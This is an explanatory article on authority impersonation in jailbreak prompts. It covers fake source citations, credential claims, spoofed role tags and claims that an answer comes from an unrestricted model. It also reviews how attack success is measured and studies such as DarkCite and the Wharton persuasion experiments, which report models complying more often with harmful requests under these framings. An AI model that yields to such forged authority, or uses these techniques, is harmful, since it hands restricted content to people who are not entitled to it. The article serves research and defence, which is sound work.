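# Authority impersonation in jailbreak prompts

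## What authority impersonation is and how its success is measured

Authority impersonation means writing a prompt so that a request a chatbot should refuse appears to come from a trusted source. The writer may claim that the forbidden content already appears in a research paper, that the person asking is a doctor or works for the company that built the system, or that a different model with different rules is giving the answer. These claims change the apparent backing for the request without changing what the writer wants.

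Authority impersonation is a type of jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its safety training or filters should block. A large language model first learns to continue human text. Safety training comes later, when developers adjust the model with example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding the answers people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones. Filters sit outside the model. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes them as layers around the core system, including classifiers that detect harmful material, tools that clean up prompts, and limits on the text the model may generate. It points out that many of these layers sort content by type of harm and take little account of how a user steers the model towards it.

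Security researchers distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) give examples of each in *SoK*. Tricking a translation tool into writing computer code is only an injection, because the tool has broken nothing but its application's rules. If someone tricks a model that has no application instructions into producing dangerous content, that is only a jailbreak. Some attacks are both, and attackers can use forged authority in either.

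### Goal and framing

The writer of a jailbreak prompt can vary two parts of it, which *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) calls the goal and the framing. The goal is the thing requested, and the framing is how the prompt presents it. The payload is the forbidden content that the prompt is meant to obtain. The distinction between goal and framing comes from framing theory, which studies human judgement. In its standard medical example, people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", although both state the same fact. Farzam and colleagues argue that framing has a comparable effect on language models, so a new framing can turn a refusal into an answer even when the goal stays the same. They also present a formal model of this idea.

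The same researchers acknowledge that the two parts are not fully independent, because some goals and framings cannot be combined in a fluent prompt. For example, a citation to a cardiology journal adds no authority to a question about a door.

### The four forms

As a harmless example, suppose a company runs a chat assistant for staff and visitors, and the assistant should not give out the code to the storeroom door. The code stands in for content that safety training would protect, because a secret protected only by the company's own instructions is, strictly speaking, a target for injection. The assistant refuses a visitor who simply asks for the code. The visitor can then pursue the same goal by borrowing an authority in any of four ways.

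With a source claim, the visitor makes an assertion about where the content comes from and doesn't need to claim any rank. The visitor says that the code already appears in a trusted document, such as the staff handbook, and asks the assistant to quote the line. If the assistant accepts this, whoever wrote the handbook is responsible for the code, and the assistant has only repeated it.

In a speaker claim, the person at the keyboard says they hold the authority themselves. The visitor writes as the facilities manager, or as a fire inspector who needs access, so the request looks like one they have a right to make. Responsibility for the answer passes to the inspector, who has apparently vouched for how the code will be used.

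Role imitation depends on the different levels of authority that a model gives to parts of its input. In Damianakis and Psounis's summary of several vendors' documents, the trainer's safety rules come first, followed by the provider's system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not normally see), the application developer's instructions, and the user's message. Web pages and retrieved documents have no authority to instruct the model. A visitor can imitate one of the higher parts by writing what looks like a company notice that they have clearance. Another version looks like the assistant's own reasoning, in which it has already decided to share the code. In both versions, the visitor claims authority through the format of the text, which makes the company or the assistant's own earlier judgement appear responsible.

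The last form is the model claim, in which the visitor says that the reply comes from another model. This may be the building's "original" assistant from before the restrictions, or a superior system whose answers the present assistant only passes on. The present assistant's rules then seem not to apply, since they bind a different speaker.

Attacks often combine these. One template from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, puts a speaker claim inside a role imitation. The message is written in ordinary prose as if from the user, and a tag around it presents it as a notice to the model.

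### Where the definition stops

Authority impersonation is a framing that *falsely* gives the request or the requested content a trusted origin. This excludes open fiction. A visitor who asks for a short story in which a guard reads out the storeroom code may well be attempting a jailbreak, but has asserted nothing about the real world. The model claim is the closest to fiction. Asking the model to play an unrestricted assistant is role play, but stating as fact that the answer comes from an unrestricted assistant is impersonation. Damianakis and Psounis, however, put a claimed change of the model's identity in one class whether the writer presents it as pretence or as fact.

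Citing a source honestly is also not authority impersonation. An employee who pastes in a page of the real handbook and asks what a sentence means is telling the truth about where the text came from.

A message from the real facilities manager may match an impostor's word for word, and an assistant that has only the text cannot tell them apart. The manager impersonates no one under the definition, but the two messages look identical to anyone labeling prompts. Damianakis and Psounis deliberately designed their labels so that annotators can apply them from the text alone, without guessing at intent. Counts based on such labels therefore include all authority claims, whether true or false. Damianakis and Psounis list verifying authority outside the prompt among the countermeasures for this class, which in the office would mean asking the manager to log in.

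A request's purpose determines whether it is harmful, but whether it is impersonation depends on whether its stated origin is true. If the handbook prints the code and the visitor accurately says so, the visitor has not impersonated anyone, though the assistant may still be right to refuse. If the handbook exists but prints no codes, the visitor's claim is impersonation, and simply checking that the handbook exists won't expose it. It is also impersonation to cite a genuine policy as approving a request that it doesn't approve. The same three cases arise with a research paper and a dangerous payload.

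### How published taxonomies sort it

Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier taxonomies and label schemes and found that most organise attacks by features such as the attacker's aim or the route by which the text arrives, rather than by how the text is built. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, published in October 2026, uses only the text's construction. They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions, each based on one part of the text: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, and the form of the response. An attacker can change any of these parts without changing the request, so PIAtlas has a class for each. The six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms.

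The important distinction in authority impersonation is whether a prompt gives the model a reason to comply or fakes the source of the text. Claiming in a sentence to be the system administrator counts as social engineering, while making the same claim with a role label, a tag or a fake tool result counts as structural spoofing. According to Damianakis and Psounis, social engineering exploits a susceptibility to social pressure that models pick up from human writing, whereas structural spoofing exploits the trust in conversational formats that they learn in later training. Defending against social engineering therefore requires training against persuasion, and defending against structural spoofing requires reliably separating trusted from untrusted text. Only 8 of the 29 earlier classification schemes in their main comparison include structural spoofing as a category.

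They also had a language model label 8,663 attack texts and checked 300 of the labels against the first author's own. Agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Structural spoofing appeared in about 35% of the templates from published benchmarks and in 76% of those from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. The shares for social engineering were 29% and 67%. These figures describe prompt injection, since the researchers left out dedicated jailbreak benchmarks, and social engineering also includes flattery, urgency and threats. The figures therefore don't measure authority impersonation in jailbreaks, but they suggest that attackers who face a live defence use both classes more often.

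Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven families, drawn from the literature and from a student red-teaming exercise, and authority turns up in three of them. Their impersonation family covers prompts that give the *model* a role, such as a malicious expert or an unfiltered AI, so the word has nearly the opposite sense from a speaker claim. Persuasion includes appeals to real or fabricated authority. Privilege escalation covers claimed administrator roles, announcements that the model is in a developer mode, and even capital letters that mimic a command. Going by the definitions in the two taxonomies, the closest places for the four forms are these:

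| Form | Damianakis and Psounis | Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source claim | Social engineering (document guise, endorsement, cited evidence) | Persuasion (authority and norms) |
| Speaker claim | Social engineering (insider identity, expert credentials) | Persuasion or privilege escalation |
| Role imitation | Structural spoofing | Privilege escalation, or goal conflict where fake text poses as conversation history |
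| Model claim | Scenario framing (unrestricted AI, special mode) | Impersonation, or privilege escalation where the prompt declares the model jailbroken |

A figure for "impersonation" under one scheme and a figure for "authority" under another may therefore have few prompts in common.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate, or ASR. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common version, which counts requests:

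$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of forbidden requests, *q* a request, *y* one of up to *K* answers to it, and *J* the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The bracket equals 1 if any answer succeeds. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the number of violating answers by the number evaluated. The two measures agree when each request gets one answer. If every request gets ten answers and exactly one is harmful, the first measure gives 100% and the second 10%.

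Extra attempts alone can raise the first version. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, *p* is 1%, and the chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts even though the attack hasn't improved.

The choice of judge matters even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests against three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, and applied three judging procedures. Keyword matching counts any answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier gives each answer a risk score. The third procedure uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers, in this case Qwen3-30B with the scoring instructions of an earlier benchmark called StrongREJECT. In the published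 formula a refusal scores zero, and any other answer scores

$$z = \frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

where *s* is how specific the answer is and *c* how convincing, each from 1 to 5. A score above 0.5 counts as success, so an answer needs at least seven of the ten points. Pooled over the three models, three of the eight methods came out as follows:

| Method | Keywords | Classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
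| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight by keywords and last by the LLM judge. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. This explains much of the gap, because such a response contains no refusal but gives no help. In the other rows, the LLM judge passed many stories and persuasive prompts that the classifier failed, so it is not always the stricter measure.

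Persuasive rewording is the method closest to authority impersonation, and its measured attack success rate ranges from 6.7% to 62.0% for the same attack, depending on the judge. Even the middle rate, 52.7%, calls for caution because Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the results. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment and had no independent labels to check the judge against, so their results don't show which of the three rates is most accurate.

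Source claims are especially hard to score, as the storeroom example shows. An assistant that replies "the handbook tells visitors to ask at reception" uses no refusal phrase, so keyword matching may record a successful attack. An assistant that invents a page number and a four-digit code gives a specific and convincing answer that could also satisfy the LLM judge, even though the code doesn't open the door. The StrongREJECT ratings measure specificity and convincingness but don't separately test whether the content is correct.

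A fair test also gives the plain request the same number of tries as the authority framing. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 unaltered requests 100 times, at a common default setting for randomness. A single attempt at each request had scored zero under all three procedures. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier, 50% by the LLM judge and about 42% by an informal manual reading. An authority framing tried many times could therefore look more effective than a plain request tried once, even if the framing contributed nothing.

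### The MLCommons benchmark

The benchmark from MLCommons, an organisation that publishes tests for AI systems, includes such a comparison. Maple and colleagues sent 264 hazardous requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks, and used the same set of LLM judges to grade both sets of answers. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap. Role-play and template attacks had the highest average rate, 35.7%, while encoding tricks, direct overrides and small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. The researchers could not say whether these models had recognised the attacks, had failed to understand the altered prompts, or had given answers that the judges misgraded.

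The judges often disagreed with human labels, passing 16.4% of violating answers as safe and flagging 37.9% of safe answers as violating. The second figure cannot hold across the whole benchmark. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers and caught most of the unsafe ones would report at least 37.9% of any system's answers as unsafe, but the overall rate under attack was half that. The labelled answers must have been harder to grade, or otherwise different, so nobody can use their error rates to correct the published results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

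A more direct gap for authority impersonation is that the benchmark gives no success rate for "Content Framing & Deception", the one of its eight attack categories where a source claim would most naturally fall. Maple and colleagues implemented an attack from that category but withheld the results after finding a limitation in the evaluator during validation, so the published figures cover eleven of the twelve attacks. When Damianakis and Psounis matched older schemes to their own, they placed part of this category under "document guise", the technique of presenting a request as a research paper, a legal text or a manual.

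## Attributing harmful content to a paper, repository or other trusted source

A source claim turns a request for content into a request for a report on a document. In the storeroom example, the visitor might ask the assistant to summarise the staff handbook's section on door codes.

The visitor can cite a section without supplying it, even if it doesn't exist. If the document is invented or irrelevant, the prompt gives the assistant no text to summarise, so anything it writes about the code comes from its own instructions, its training or guesswork. The answer may still begin "According to the staff handbook", which wrongly credits the payload to that document.

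Models often write about things that don't exist as if they were real. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, recombined parts of real names into 62,411 names for non-existent diseases, conferences, elections and the like, and dropped any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six open-weight models treated the named thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what the name meant, a question that presupposes it exists. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1-8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3-12B. A source claim also presupposes that its document exists, so the last step of the framing is plausible. But none of the questions asked for anything forbidden, so these rates don't show that the framing gets a model past a refusal.

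### The 2024 citation attack

*The Dark Side of Trust* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, November 2024) reports the main experiment on source claims, which tested an attack called DarkCite. For each forbidden request, one language model made up a citation on the same subject, and the researchers then asked a second model, the target, to report on the cited work. The targets were Llama 2-7B, Llama 3-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, all since superseded. The requests came from AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful instructions, and the researchers used a classifier, Llama Guard 3, to judge the answers. They tried each prompt three times and counted the attack as a success if at least one answer was harmful.

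The best earlier method in the comparison was PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques. The results for four of the targets are below. The DarkCite figure for Claude 3 is inferred from the four-model average.

| Method | Tries per request | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAP | up to 120 | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% | 61% |
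| DarkCite | 3 | 76% | 97% | 83% | about 8% | 66% |

DarkCite succeeded for 45% of requests on Llama 3. Success rates varied much more between models than between the two methods. Almost every attack in the study failed on Claude 3, while nearly all the citations worked on GPT-3.5.

If the three tries were independent and every request equally hard, a rate of 76% would mean about 38% on each try. The plain requests had only one try, but two more would hardly have closed the 76-point gap. DarkCite's lead over PAP is less certain. It averages five points, and PAP was ahead on GPT-4. The methods may also have been tested on different samples, which would make the average hard to interpret. All 24 rates listed for the six earlier methods are even numbers, as they would be if each method had been tested on 50 requests, but DarkCite's rates of 97% and 83% cannot come from 50 requests.

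Llama Guard 3, like the StrongREJECT ratings, doesn't check whether an answer is correct. In one exchange that Yang and colleagues print, the model credits invented authors with a "methodology" and then lists stages so broad that anyone could have guessed them. A judge can reasonably call that a safeguard failure, but that verdict doesn't show how often the attack produced usable information.

The researchers also varied the type of source. Citations to research papers and code repositories succeeded more often than citations to blogs or news. They took this as evidence of authority bias, a tendency to trust or obey something because of its apparent source. However, the comparison changed more than the source. In their example, the research paper's title describes a comprehensive guide to the subject, while the social-media post only announces that a report has come out. A model might respond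 to the offer of a guide, whatever its source. *Paper Summary Attack* (2025) later reported that summaries of academic papers could also weaken safeguards, and that papers about language-model safety had the strongest effect.

### The training-data explanation

The most effective type of source also seemed to depend on the subject. For example, Yang and colleagues found that models complied more readily with requests about malware when the prompt cited a code repository. They attribute this to where each kind of risky text is common in training data. If text about malware often appears in repositories, citing a repository should make such text a more probable continuation and a refusal less probable. On this account, the effect comes from learned associations between sources and subjects rather than a general tendency to defer to institutions.

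To test the idea, the researchers checked each entry in six public datasets for risky words, using about 30 keywords for each of ten kinds of risk. Each dataset stood for one type of source: titles of scientific papers, code files, Wikipedia, book titles and descriptions, news articles, and tweets. The kinds of risk were unevenly spread across the sources. Attack success on Llama 2 was also uneven, and the researchers connected the two patterns. In some places they call the link likely, but in a summary of their findings they write that biases in the training data cause the vulnerability.

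The counts support much less than that. The malware list includes "code", "security" and "attack", so an ordinary program or a page of computer security advice could count as malware content. The list for political campaigning includes "support" and "platform", and the one for financial advice includes "trust" and "returns". A whole code file also has many more chances to contain a keyword than a paper's title does, because it is longer. The datasets are also only stand-ins for the models' training data, which the developers have not released.

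Even a perfect count would show only a correlation. When a subject is common in repositories, a repository citation may also read more naturally, or asking for a repository's contents may lead the model to write code instead of prose. Either could raise the success rate even if the training data had no effect. The score that DarkCite uses to select a source type for each request gives the training-data share a weight of 0.1 and past success a weight of 0.9, so its results would look much the same if the training-data explanation were wrong.

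Yang and colleagues also propose that a citation leads the model to recall a hidden document and answer from it. They compare this to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and places them in the prompt. They measured the probabilities that a model gave to successive words with no citation, with a citation, and with a citation plus a full document. The results with a citation were similar whether or not the document was included, and both were far from the results with no citation. But the target model had written the documents itself by expanding the same invented citations, so one would expect adding them to make little difference. Since the cited works were made up, the model also had no original to recall.

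### Whether the source label has an effect of its own

Two studies from 2026 isolate the source much better, though neither involves forbidden requests. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting facts about a fictional person, building or event and asked which was right. They measured how far the answer moved once each fact had a named source:

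$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

Here *P(A | C)* is the probability that the model picks fact A when neither fact has a source, and *P(A | C′)* is the same probability when both do. A positive value means that A's source added more support than the other fact's source did. The researchers presented 7,440 pairs of facts, each in both orders. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social-media users, and agencies generally ranked above newspapers. The sources were fictional too, so the models must have been responding to the type of source rather than to memories of a particular one. Repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference.

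*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight recent models on trivia questions with a short note added to endorse a wrong answer. When the note credited the answer to a "verified source", seven of the models abandoned between 45% and 88% of their previously correct answers. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. For the five open-weight models, the researchers also varied only how authoritative the note sounded. The most hedged wording always changed the fewest answers, and crediting a "verified source" always changed the most.

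They also looked inside the open-weight models. For each one they took the average difference between its internal activations with and without a wrong answer credited to a source, which gives a direction *v*. They then removed that direction from an activation *h*:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

In three of the models, this cut agreement with the wrong source by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points. Removing a direction fitted to a user's endorsement of the same answer had much less effect. These models therefore process a source's endorsement at least partly separately from a user's. Whether the same mechanism weakens refusals is still an open question, because safety training reinforces refusals but not correct trivia answers.

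The closest test within a jailbreak is in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language* (Ge, Kirtane and colleagues, 2025), which concerns social stereotypes. The researchers summarised real papers as if they showed that stereotyping is beneficial, and put the summary in the target model's system message with an instruction to give biased replies. GPT-4 graded the replies from 0 for no bias to 4 for extreme bias. GPT-4o averaged 0 without the summary and 1.71 with it. Its scores fell when the researchers removed the authors' names or the names of the journals and conferences, which suggests that these signs of authority contributed to the effect. The scores rose slightly when the summary was rewritten for schoolchildren, so the effect did not depend on academic style. On GPT-4o-mini, none of the changes made much difference.

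That experiment removed the names but kept the one-sided argument and the instruction, so it measures what names add to an attack with other effective parts. Invented papers did about as well as real ones on several models. On GPT-4o they did better, with a mean of 2.25 over the four kinds of bias tested. (The printed average of 2.56 is higher than all four category scores, so it must be an error.) But Ge and colleagues found that the invented papers contained more biased material than the real ones, which could explain the better result.

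### Three rival explanations

Attributing harmful content to a source also makes the task look like summarising, which is usually harmless. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found a similar effect with genuine documents. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first alone and then with five passages from Wikipedia. The passages markedly changed the behaviour of eight models, mostly for the worse. Llama 3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and was still 7.9% when the passages contained nothing unsafe. The models often added harmful material from their own knowledge, although the researchers had told them to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training covers direct questions better than it covers reporting on documents. If so, DarkCite could work without any deference to authority, since the training would cover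 reports on blogs just as poorly. Something else would then have to explain why papers work better than blogs.

Prompt length is a less likely explanation. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open-weight models harmful questions with no document, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same subject but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. Every model gave the most unsafe answers with documents containing the answer and the fewest with random ones, so length alone did not make the models less safe. Some of the safe answers may not reflect caution, because a model given irrelevant documents can simply reply that they don't contain the answer. Still, a made-up citation adds only a line or two, far less than the passages in either study.

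The on-topic documents are more relevant to source claims because they bring up the subject without supplying the payload. They raised the rate of unsafe answers clearly in Qwen 2.5 and slightly in Phi-4, but left it near or below its starting level in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. These results only partly agree with those of An and colleagues, who used older models, different questions and a single judge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser required two out of three judges to agree. Any effect of reporting on a document seems to depend heavily on the model.

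The third rival explanation is that the rewording alone might be enough to get an answer, since a source claim usually replaces a blunt request with neutral, scholarly vocabulary. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) gave eight models requests to help with scientific misconduct and rewrote them one feature at a time. The largest effect came from turning an instruction into a question about whether the action would be acceptable, which raised refusals from 52% to 88%. That change alters part of the goal as well as the framing, because someone who asks whether an action is acceptable has not yet asked for help with it.

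Meguimtsop and Acuna also asked the models directly whether the most covert requests involved misconduct. The models identified 91% of them, but refused about a third when given the same requests as tasks. The disguised wording therefore didn't prevent the models from recognising the problem when asked about it. The 91% should be discounted somewhat, because the models also called about a quarter of the legitimate requests misconduct. A judgement made in a separate conversation also doesn't show whether a model detects misconduct while it is writing an answer.

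### Controls that would separate the explanations

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time, with the same number of tries for every prompt. In the storeroom example it would need conditions like these:

| Prompt | Compare with | A higher success rate would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for the code | – | Baseline |
| Direct request in neutral vocabulary | Plain request | Rewording |
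| Request to summarise what is known about the code, no source | Neutral direct request | The summarising task |
| Same summary request plus a line of irrelevant text | Summary request, no source | Length |
| Same summary request citing a visitor's blog | Summary request with irrelevant text | The presence of any citation |
| Same citation with "staff handbook" in place of "visitor's blog" | Blog version | The authority of the source |

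The blog and the handbook would need the same title, so that neither seemed to offer more than the other. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that such matching is practical. It tested whether models continue harmful behaviour found in their prompts, and paired each harmful document with a safe one on the same subject, matched in length to within two words. It presented both kinds with and without an instruction to carry on in the same way.

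The training-data explanation makes a further prediction about subjects. Take two subjects and two sources, where subject *t*₁ is common in source *s*₁ and subject *t*₂ is common in source *s*₂, and calculate

$$\Delta = [\mathrm{ASR}(t_1,s_1) - \mathrm{ASR}(t_1,s_2)] - [\mathrm{ASR}(t_2,s_1) - \mathrm{ASR}(t_2,s_2)]$$

If models simply defer more to one source than to the other, the advantage should be about the same for both subjects and Δ should be near zero, but Δ should be positive if the pairing of subject and source matters. Researchers could run this on OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, and count what the model was trained on.

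A positive Δ would still be a correlation, and only changing the training could establish the cause. Two studies of pre-training come close to the necessary method. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses before training documents and found that a suitable address in a later prompt could improve a model's answers and reduce harmful ones. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that models trained with such context were easier to steer, but it used only small models of 1.5 billion parameters and could not explain why the addresses helped. Someone could use the same technique to move a harmless subject from one source to another during training, then check whether the source label's influence moved with it, but neither study did this.

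### Tests on models from 2026

Several studies from 2026 test framings on much newer models than those in the DarkCite experiment, but none isolates the effect of attributing content to a trusted source. *SciIntBench* (2026), which supplied the misconduct requests for Meguimtsop and Acuna, found that the average refusal rate fell from 79.4% for the most overt wording to 28.3% for the most covert. Newer models usually refused more often than their predecessors, but the gap between wordings remained. The covert requests differ from the overt ones in many ways, so the results don't show which differences caused the drop.

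*DeflectBench* (2026) has the same limitation. It asked models to produce fallacious arguments under seven framings, and framing the task as coaching almost eliminated some refusals. The framings changed the assigned role, output format, named target and stated intention at the same time. *DeflectBench* attributes the effect to the request's structure as a whole.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts under four framings, one of which gave the user a legitimate research context. This framing is closer to a speaker claim than to a source claim, because it lends credibility to the user rather than to a document. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 94.4% to 100% of the prompts under every framing, while several models from other companies changed their behaviour sharply under one of the framings.

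## Claiming to be an expert or official

A speaker claim can be as short as one sentence telling a medical chatbot that a question about lethal doses comes from a nurse.

A true credential is a good reason to answer some questions. Nurses need to know which doses are lethal in order to avoid them, so a question about lethal doses is less likely to have a harmful purpose when a nurse asks it. But an impostor can make the same claim, and the assistant has no way to check it.

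Claiming a high rank might also work even when it reveals nothing about the user's purpose, if models tend to comply with important people regardless of what they ask for. A careful assistant should consider the user's likely purpose and ignore rank that gives no evidence of it. Most experiments so far concern rank rather than purpose.

### The principle of authority

Authority is one of psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion. People comply more readily when a credible expert or official seems to back a request. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro et al., 2025) cites a 1966 hospital study in which nurses followed improper medical orders more often when a telephone caller claimed to be a physician. The nurses had only the caller's voice to go on, much as a chatbot has only text.

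Cialdini and his coauthors suggest that language models learn the same habit from human writing. Training text contains many passages in which someone states a title or qualification and someone else then agrees or obeys. A model trained to predict such text should assign a higher probability to compliance after a title. Later training may strengthen the pattern, because human raters tend to reward polite, cooperative answers.

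The researchers consider this account plausible but have not tested it. Two of them told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that models are more likely to do something if a survey of people recommends it, while a survey of AIs has no effect. That would fit a habit learned from human text, but they gave no figures.

### The 2026 Wharton experiment

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, is the largest test of Cialdini's principles on recent models. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash how to synthesise six regulated substances: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a precursor chemical. All three models reasoned before answering.

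For each principle, the researchers wrote a treatment prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. An LLM judge graded each answer as a refusal, partial compliance (some chemistry but no key quantities or temperatures) or full compliance. According to Dolan, the published rates count both partial and full compliance, and human raters checked 70 of the grades. The judge's grades correlated with the raters' at about 0.73.

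Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Authority raised it from 25% to 35% in the three models combined. Compliance rose for every combination of model and principle, so authority had some effect on each model, but two of the 21 increases were not statistically significant. The ten-point rise for authority could be about ten points in each model, or nearly thirty in one and almost nothing in the others.

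The table shows these results beside those for the drug request in the group's 2025 study of an older model, GPT-4o mini.

| Principle | 2026 control | 2026 treatment | 2025 control | 2025 treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment (an easier request first) | 47% | 83% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 24% | 31% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
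| Scarcity (little time left) | 54% | 63% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

The 2026 authority prompt casts the model as a chemistry student in a fictional scene, who sees Marie Curie and an unknown woman standing nearby. In the control, the unknown woman walks over and asks how to make the substance, and in the treatment, Curie does. The experiment therefore measures how an authority figure in a story affects the answer, not what happens when a user claims a credential of their own.

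The control rates are a stronger reason to doubt that the result shows a successful jailbreak. In the researchers' example, the control for commitment is just the question with nothing added, and the models complied with it 47% of the time. If that example is typical, asking plainly worked better than having Marie Curie ask. The story seems to have made the models more cautious, and using Curie's name only partly offset that effect.

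Invoking the student's sister was more effective than invoking a Nobel laureate. In the unity prompts, which used a similar scene, replacing the stranger with the sister raised compliance from 23% to 45%. In the most striking case, reported by the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request rose from 6% to 66%. A sister has no professional reason to want a controlled steroid, so the models were apparently responding to social cues in the story, and expertise was not the strongest of them.

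Two of the researchers' choices also limit how far the figures generalise. They picked substances that models neither always refused nor always complied with, which makes a change easier to detect but leaves out the requests that models refuse most firmly. They also adapted their wording to the models. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance rates "plummet" when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, so the team needed subtler versions. For time pressure, they hid a reboot countdown in a long list of dull technical details. A user who openly claims an impressive title may therefore do worse than these averages suggest. The need to adapt the wording also weakens the researchers' conclusion that such tactics require no special expertise.

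### How the 2025 study differed

The earlier experiment used 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini to test two requests: to call the user a jerk, and to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. In the authority condition, the user said that Andrew Ng, described as a world-famous AI developer, had promised that the model would help. In the control condition, the user attributed the same promise to Jim Smith, described as someone who knew nothing about AI. Compliance rose from 31.9% in the control condition to 72.4% in the authority condition for the insult request, and from 4.7% to 95.2% for the lidocaine request.

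Compliance rose by about 65 percentage points on average. On their web page, Meincke and colleagues say the model became "65% more likely to comply", which understates the change, since compliance became more than four times as frequent. The bare requests appear again as the controls for commitment, where the model complied 18.8% of the time for the insult and 0.7% for the drug. On this older model, using Ng's name therefore clearly produced more compliance than asking plainly.

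It is less clear that the model was deferring to rank. Someone who builds AI systems is likely to know more than Jim Smith about what an AI system is allowed to do, so GPT-4o mini may have treated the promise as evidence about its own rules. The user also claims an expert's backing rather than their own expertise. The model could process these two kinds of claim differently, as happened in Kumar and Chopra's trivia experiments.

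The effect also varied with the model and the request. When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect across all principles fell to about 28 percentage points. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others changed from request to request. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion did not raise compliance in 22 of the 49 combinations of principle and request, because the model either always complied with the control or always refused. In the rest, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

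The effect of authority shrank from 65 points in 2025 to 10 in 2026. The researchers attribute the general decline partly to the newer models' reasoning and partly to the easier insult request in the first study. The insult request explains little, because in 2025 the seven principles together raised compliance about as much for lidocaine (38 points) as for the insult (39 points). But lidocaine is an easier request than a controlled opioid, and the authority prompts and grading also changed between the studies. The two studies therefore don't show how much of the decline came from better models.

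### Orders from a superior, and other human techniques

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) more closely resembles the case of the nurses and the telephone caller. It gave 20 models multiple-choice decisions in which two of the four options were unsafe, such as proceeding without consent or ignoring an allergy alert. Each model played a member of hospital staff. Some prompts added a direct order from a superior, while others added urgency, a threat, or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility.

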